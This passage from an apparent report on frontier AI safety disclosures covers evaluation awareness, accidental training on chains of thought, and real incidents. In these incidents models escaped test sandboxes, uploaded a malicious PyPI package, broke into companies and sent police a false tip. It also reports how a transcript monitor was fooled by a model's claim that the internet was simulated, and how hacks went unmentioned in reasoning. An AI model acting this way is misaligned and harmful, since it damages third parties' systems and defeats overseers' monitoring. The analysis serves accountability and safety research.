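If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in the 43% of transcripts where awareness shaped its choices, and the other 57% show how it really behaves, its true rate of misbehaviour would be 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75 times the reported rate. This rough upper bound implies a fairly modest correction, but it fails if the investigator missed some cases of awareness, or if the scenarios the model recognised as tests were the ones in which it would otherwise have behaved worst. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is "more prevalent than we believe".

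An experiment can measure the effect more directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task, both with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

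Across the whole set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, which looks like a large improvement in honesty. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task that had flawed scoring and was not built as a trap. The results suggest that part of the improvement came from recognizing traps, though peralice called the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison with and without the line used a single task.

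Developers can run a stronger version of this experiment because they can change the model's internal states. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and ran its tests again. Deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier model, which Anthropic called moderately concerning. If reports gave the change caused by suppression beside each audit score, readers could see how much of the good behaviour depended on the model representing the situation as a test.

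## Which failures and accidents reports admit

Developers admit three kinds of failure: mistakes they made while training a model, bad behaviour they found in testing, and harm the model caused outside the company. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, and victims may notice the harm, but a training mistake usually leaves evidence only in the developer's own records.

Developers found most of the problems they admit in release reports by testing, including declines in safety scores between versions. For example, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4.8 card that the model was somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but that safeguards closed the gap in practice. Such admissions are useful, but they cover only behaviour the developer thought to test.

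### Accidental training on the chain of thought

Developers read a model's chain of thought to catch cheating or harmful plans. This works only if training has not taught the model to keep them out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the grader that scores a model during reinforcement learning.

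Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.7 card that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to this kind of supervision in 7.8% of episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error affected the earlier models Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, exposing about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it.

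Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes two other cases. An earlier error exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and a miscommunication led to exposure for Opus 4. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the earlier Opus 4.6 error. The criticism is fair, but Redwood could make it only because Anthropic had published the errors.

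In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. This may well be true, but Anthropic accidentally broke this rule twice while training the next Opus model. Unless a company also explains how it checked, a statement like this describes only what the company intended.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are more than 90 pages into Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google says the run was small and "not part of any production model" (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026), so the mistake did not occur in training Argon itself.

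During that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for the telltale words would have recorded fewer hacks even though the model was cheating more.

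Only Google could have found out why its model mentioned hacking less as training went on, because outsiders have neither the intermediate versions of a model nor the code that rewarded it. A user who noticed that a model rarely writes about cheating could not tell whether it rarely cheats or has learned not to mention it. Google could compare the start of training with the end, and it had a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

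OpenAI made a comparable disclosure in May 2026. According to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI announced that it had found a limited amount of accidental grading of chains of thought, which affected released models. OpenAI's full account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, says that GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

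In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That is a good result for such a disclosure, and it depended on OpenAI publishing its analysis as well as the error. Anthropic's 7.8% is the share of training that the error reached, and Google's figures measure what happened to a different model, so readers can't combine them to estimate how much harder Opus 4.7 became to monitor.

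### Incidents in tests and internal use

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Over five days they broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and identified three incidents the next day. In each, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise and told the model it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing company, gave the model access, and it broke into real systems.

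Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, where 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later reasoned that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

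Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

Another case came from an ordinary web-browsing test in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and used the tip form to report having seen "someone matching the description". The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

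According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28 and disclosed it on October 9. The disclosure also covers Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions on paid data.

The table compares the dates of Anthropic's incidents with what the company had published about each model.

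| Incident | Event | Found | Published | What Anthropic had published about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | September | A February report rating sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company that shares its fictional target's name | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | A card that disclosed the chain-of-thought error |
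| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | A card that described milder forms of the same behaviour |
| Internal research model breaks into a company's application | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | No card, because the model was unreleased |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | A card older than the incident |

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. The company took up to almost four months to find the three it discovered in July, then six days to publish them. The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days and became public 11 days after that. Philadelphia's police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

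Anthropic published these incidents soon after finding them, which is encouraging but proves little about its candour. It chose which incidents to publish, and outsiders can't see how long it has withheld any others.

Victims did not reliably notice incidents either. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the July incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The notification email about the police tip went to spam.

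Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one during testing in August, according to CNN, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

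### What the cards said before and after

Anthropic learned of the three July incidents on July 24, the date on its card for Claude Opus 5. That card says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" and that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. The first statement may still be literally correct, because a model can share an old problem without having a new one. But the comparison was with Fable 5, which shares a card with Mythos 5 and so is closely related to a model whose worst behaviour Anthropic was only just discovering.

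Anthropic's earlier cards contained some warning signs. One described Fable 5 finding excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Another described Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. Anthropic now considers the 2026 incidents more severe cases of the same two tendencies, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. It admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

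Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

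Anthropic revises its cards, but mostly for smaller matters. In February 2026, for example, it corrected one test score in the Opus 4.6 card from 70.7% to 70.6%. It published the account of that model's January break-in as a separate post, seven months later. The post's introduction lists measures including new tests, better monitoring and a regular process for publishing findings beyond the cards, but not revising the cards of the models involved.

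Later cards contain some of this information. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section with results on biased reasoning in newer models. That helps people choosing a new model, but someone still using Opus 4.7 has little reason to read that card. Without a note in the original card, they would need to already know about the incident to find the account of it.

### Worse models or better searches

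A run of admissions could mean that models are getting worse or that developers are getting better at finding failures. A simple formula separates the possibilities:

expected admissions = n × r × d × p

Here n is the number of times the developer runs the model, r is the share of runs in which the model does something seriously wrong, d is the chance that the developer finds such a run, and p is the chance that it then publishes the failure. Only r describes the model's behaviour, so the number of admissions can also rise because the developer gives its models more work, searches more carefully or becomes more open. New laws on incident reporting could also raise p.

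Anthropic admitted a burst of failures in the summer of 2026 mostly because it was searching harder for them. The earliest incident happened in January, but the company began its large search in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and then widened it from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. Dating the failures by publication would wrongly suggest that Claude started breaking into companies in July.

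The best evidence about r comes from giving old and new models the same test. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that had no solution inside the permitted area and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. On this test, Mythos 5 really was much worse than the models before it, and its successors were safer than it was, but no safer than Opus 4.6.

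A second test gives a more favourable trend. Anthropic measured how often models tried to get past the boundary of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running code. The rate was 56% for Opus 4.6, 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic's caption says Mythos 5 was the likeliest to try, but its chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher, at 70%.)

Biased reasoning was also worse in several older models than in the newest ones. On a scale where 10 is worst, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2, while models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 6. Anthropic had not been tracking the behaviour closely before the incidents, so readers can infer almost nothing about those models from its earlier silence on the subject.

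These results fit both explanations, that Anthropic found more because it searched more and that one of the models it examined was unusually reckless. As with the behavioural audit, the percentages can't be applied to ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

A developer can measure d by checking whether its monitors catch failures it already knows about. Anthropic tried this with one of its offline monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. This is another reason to worry about training mistakes that make the reasoning less trustworthy,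 since they can lower d without changing how often the model misbehaves.

Two independent searches of the same records would also help estimate the total number of failures. If one search finds a failures, the other finds b, and c failures appear in both, ecologists' standard estimate of the total is ab/c. Anthropic's July search found three serious incidents, and its wider search found those three and the January one, so the estimate is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean there are none left to find. But the searches were not independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the wider search, so the estimate is probably too low.

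### When a report lists no failures

A report that lists no failures is reassuring only if the developer looked hard enough to find any. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has caused a serious incident. A report of no incidents should lower that estimate to about 9% if the developer would have found and published nine in ten such incidents, but only to about 47% if it would have found and published one in ten.

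In February, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Nobody at the company knew then that an early version of the model had already broken into other organisations' systems. The rating concerned catastrophic outcomes, so a single break-in would not have settled it, but the break-in was relevant evidence that Anthropic didn't have.

After scanning 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported in September that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity" to the four break-ins. Later that month, it found the false police tip. The scan may have included the tip but classed it as less serious, or it may not have covered that test. The earlier result covered only the scanned transcripts and cases at least as severe as the break-ins, so it did not rule out other failures.

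Readers therefore need to know what a search covered. In August, US lawmakers led by Rep. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for a timeline of each incident. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not.

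Reports sometimes omit a finding because nobody has a way to test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its chain of thought better than any current model. Outsiders didn't know this when Google released it, because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. Such an omission isn't evidence that the developer was careless or that the model is safe.

Reports of minor problems are evidence that a developer looked for failures, because a serious search of real use nearly always finds some. The first stage of Anthropic's wider scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, nearly all of which turned out to be nothing serious. The company's cards also report minor lapses, such as the rare workarounds that its monitoring found in internal use of Mythos 5.1. If a developer whose models do millions of tasks reports no accidents, no near misses and no number of records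 searched, it most likely did not look or did not publish what it found.

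## What outside testers can check

External testers can independently look for failures that a developer did not look for and so could not report. With a closed model, though, they see only what the developer shares and often need its permission to publish.

### What a tester needs

Outside testers first need the right version of the model. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers usually get checkpoints, which are copies saved late in training. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the model card did not mention them. Such changes are probably harmless, but readers could not tell from the card that the model had changed.

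Testers also need a helpful-only version of the model, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Seeing the chain of thought also helps, because it can show whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it held back.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, but learn little about how the developer built it. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and receive substantial information about the model. At the highest, they can examine all its internal states, train it further and see comprehensive information, which can include training data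 and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest when a release decision depends on the results.

Outside testers need time to adapt their tests to each new model and rerun the ones that break. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

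Developers have real reasons to limit access. A tester who sees a model's word probabilities can use them to work out its size and parts of its design, and someone with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already protect comparable secrets with temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms. Those measures seem suitable for documents and test results. Staff time may be a harder limit, since someone at the company has to set up and supervise the access just before a launch.

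### What four developers told the Future of Life Institute

The institute's July 2026 index combines company survey answers with public documents. The table gives its findings on tests that outsiders ran before release.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | UK AISI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, a US government center and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI and others |
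| Deepest access | Unreleased version with its chain of thought | Helpful-only or base version, with the chain of thought for testers who need it | Version with safety filters off | Helpful-only or base version |
| Longest continuous access | Not specified | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not specified |
| Payment | Not specified | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Not specified |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | Varies; OpenAI has the final say over its card | Google's own summary; Google has the final say | Not specified |
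| Timing | Not specified | Finished after broad internal deployment | Not specified | Finished before broad internal deployment |

Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests. The institute found no public mention of tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and no details about them in xAI's model card.

OpenAI and Google both say testers' pay never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but a tester that wants to work on the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. OpenAI listed only METR, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as having no financial ties to it.

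OpenAI's testers can publish what they like about a released model if they test it independently. Results from before the release fall under a nondisclosure agreement, and testers need the company's approval to publish them. According to OpenAI, METR once published a report after such a review and noted that the redactions had not substantively changed its conclusions.

The timing of OpenAI's external tests is a more serious problem. They finished after broad internal deployment, so they could inform the public release but not the earlier decision to give the model to many of the company's staff. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so finishing external tests by the public launch is too late for some risks. Meta's answer suggests that finishing earlier is feasible.

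After release, anyone can look for jailbreaks, and some companies pay for them. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Both companies require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw, though it expects advance notice. xAI's program excludes model behaviour.

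### Testing a model and reviewing its developer's work

An external test measures what a model does, while an outside review examines whether the developer ran its own evaluations properly and drew the right conclusion from them. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of such a review for any flagship model from the nine companies in its index.

Other Anthropic models have had outside reviews, though. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and then a revised version. In May, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, again using material the public could not see. The institute probably left these reviews out because its table covers Opus 4.7.

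When METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, neither organisation knew about the model's January break-in. A reviewer can catch a bad argument or an unjustified redaction, but is much less likely to catch a failure that is missing from the developer's findings.

METR has also tried building its own assessment instead of checking a developer's. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), it spent a month examining the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR made the redacted report much easier to trust by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

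Outside testers can do all this work only if they are invited. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's August report had not done so. A review would have been especially valuable because that report covered Model 2, which the public cannot test because it is unreleased.

### One test of GPT-5.5, two accounts

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI from April 2 to 9, 2026, and published its own report. OpenAI summarized the same work in five paragraphs of its system card, so readers can compare the two.

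OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings is mostly accurate. It reported that the model beat every human expert on the question-and-answer tests, and that SecureBio had not systematically tried to jailbreak it. It also included SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It left out the scores, such as 52.0% on the virology test, the highest SecureBio had recorded.

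The accounts differ on whether the model had become safer. OpenAI's card says the tested versions had "stronger guardrails" than the company's previous leading model. Nothing in SecureBio's report clearly supports that claim. SecureBio wrote that the way these versions steered dangerous questions toward safer answers was "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4. Some of its results suggest weaker guardrails. On questions about especially dangerous pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% and GPT-5.5, the new model, refused 0.1%. That gap may come from filters, which were off for GPT-5.5 and may have been on for GPT-5.4. For this reason, SecureBio declined to draw a conclusion from a separate refusal test.

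OpenAI says it lets testers check the facts in its summaries before release, so SecureBio may have accepted the wording. Even so, someone who read only the card would believe there was an improvement that SecureBio's own report doesn't describe.

OpenAI also left out SecureBio's most useful finding about refusals. On a task that involved planning a risky protein design, the model stated a refusal in every run, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original goals. In another test, it partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts to design DNA fragments that evade safety screening, but typically submitted a partly correct answer. A program that counted refusals would have marked these runs as safe. SecureBio also found that rewording a request to sound harmless could weaken a refusal.

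SecureBio publishes its own reports partly to keep its findings from being taken out of context. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but not to hide a poor result.

### Whether downloadable weights make up for a thin report

Testers don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. DeepSeek published no safety tests for V4, and Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) supplies some of the missing results for both. CAISI downloaded the models and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly.

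To test resistance to prompt injection, CAISI hid malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, which CAISI sent with and without a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software and had no openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

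These results describe the downloaded model, and Z.ai's own online service may behave differently.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks during the tests. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows only that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems once it has a way in.

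One success in ten is also a very rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Anyone with enough computing power can now run the test another hundred times on the same Kimi K3 model. If the model were closed, outsiders would have to rely on the developer for more runs under the same conditions.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals and make their own helpful-only version, whereas testers of a closed model need the developer to supply one. Refusals therefore do little to stop someone willing to remove them. CAISI did not remove them, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

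In Charnock and colleagues' terms, published weights give everyone the highest level of access to the model but almost no information about it. They don't show what was in the training data, whether the developer trained on cases resembling a safety test, or whether a grader accidentally penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. They also don't include a record of accidents during development or of any dangerous-capability evaluations before release. The developer has to disclose these things in writing, so outside testing can't fill the gaps left by a thin report.

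Testing after release also comes too late to prevent the release. The Kimi K3 results came out on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed reports that the company later released them. If a test after that had found a serious danger, Moonshot could have warned people but not recalled the copies. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason. Such a delay is useful mainly if outsiders can test the model in the meantime.

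### Standards for testers and levels of audit

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes five parts: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over methods and conclusions, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Under its own version of these rules, SecureBio must disclose who paid for a test and say in its public report if its access was too limited to judge something important.

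AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access", but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which kinds of access are necessary in which circumstances. A developer could therefore offer a week with a filtered model and call it sufficient. The standard is valuable mainly because testers who follow it have to tell readers when their access was limited in this way.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something much broader. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

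- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's word and can assess risks across the organisation. The proposal treats it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
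- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Even the best current outside assessments are poorly suited to catching a developer that sets out to mislead. They are better at catching honest mistakes and overconfident conclusions, which are probably much more common.

Audit findings would also expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, as happened with the risk assessment of Opus 4.6.

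Some useful outside checks take little work. SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 took three experts about 22 hours in total. Workload is still an objection to outside testing. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity, and a full company audit would take far more work than testing one model. A delayed launch may be a larger burden on the developer, but it is a weak reason to skip testing when a model might be dangerous.

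Independence is harder to secure, because companies usually pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. Some contributors to their paper work for testing organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could gain from a larger market for audits. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, started through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. This would keep any one company from punishing a tester by withdrawing its money, but the industry would still pay for its own scrutiny, and each company would still control access to its models.

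Government institutes don't depend on developers for payment, but they can be less open about their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some testers, including CAISI and UK AISI for some of their work, prefer to keep their full findings private. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives CAISI's biology result in one sentence, which reports no broad increase in dangerous capabilities relative to a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The card includes no score for this result, so readers can't check how CAISI reached its conclusion.

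## Why developers publish, delay or stay silent

Developers publish safety results partly because they promised to, but the promises set no deadlines and let companies decide which releases count. In 2025 and 2026, several companies published late, published very little or left a model out. The economics of disclosure suggests why this can benefit a company even when customers treat silence as a bad sign.

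### What companies promised

In July 2023 several leading companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report on every significant new model within the agreement's scope, covering its safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if publishing those details would be irresponsible.

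The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that phrase means the frontier of July 2023, the commitments cover most later flagship models. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company owes a report only when its new model is more powerful overall than any already on the market.

Sixteen organisations, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, made a second set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish a safety framework and report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, and to announce and explain any change of approach. A company could withhold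 details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

Neither agreement sets a deadline for publishing a report, so a company can release a model, publish its report weeks later and argue that it kept its word.

### Late, thin and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 2, it told reporters that one was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The six-page card came out on April 16, about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

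The first version of the card did not mention outside testing. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a reference to external testers on April 28 without naming them. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

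Google can reasonably defend its timing, because the Seoul promises had no deadline. Its defence on outside testing is much weaker, because it had promised to explain the role of governments but did not answer when reporters asked in April whether UK or US government testers had examined the model. The lawmakers also asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. That would close a loophole, since Google had called the model "experimental" and then a "preview" while anyone could try it.

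OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released the same April. *Lacking AI safety net, some powerful models come with trust issues* quotes a spokesperson who gave the reason that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's newer reasoning models did outperform it on many benchmarks, so the company had a case if "frontier" means only the most capable models at the time. But a weaker model can still give dangerous advice or make things up, and people who used GPT-4.1 had as much reason to want safety test results as people who used o3.

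OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch, and Meta released Llama 4 with a short model card and no technical report. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Campsie and colleagues noted that xAI's documents stayed thin until Grok 4.6 in August 2026. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

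Another gap concerns what counts as a new model. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) warned about this in *the current sota model was released without safety evals*. They had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 on a biology research test of the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored surprisingly well and also had no card of its own.

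They later corrected their post, because Pro is probably not a separate model. OpenAI had already used the ordinary version's results as a proxy for Pro's in its GPT-5 card, and later did the same for GPT-5.5. Using this proxy is hardest to justify for dangerous capabilities, which Pro's extra computing power can increase. OpenAI acknowledged this for GPT-5 when it also ran its biology tests on Pro, because the ordinary version was already close to the threshold for High capability. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered doing the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

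A report can also come out on time but lack something the developer had promised to include. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. The omission was poorly timed, because less than two months earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face.

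### How far transparency fell

Individual cases can't show whether companies are becoming less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then clarify or dispute their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

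The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, but only nine of the index's 100 indicators stayed the same. Of the rest, 55 were new, and the researchers rewrote, split or merged the other 36, often to make them stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) advises keeping the new criteria in mind when comparing the two averages.

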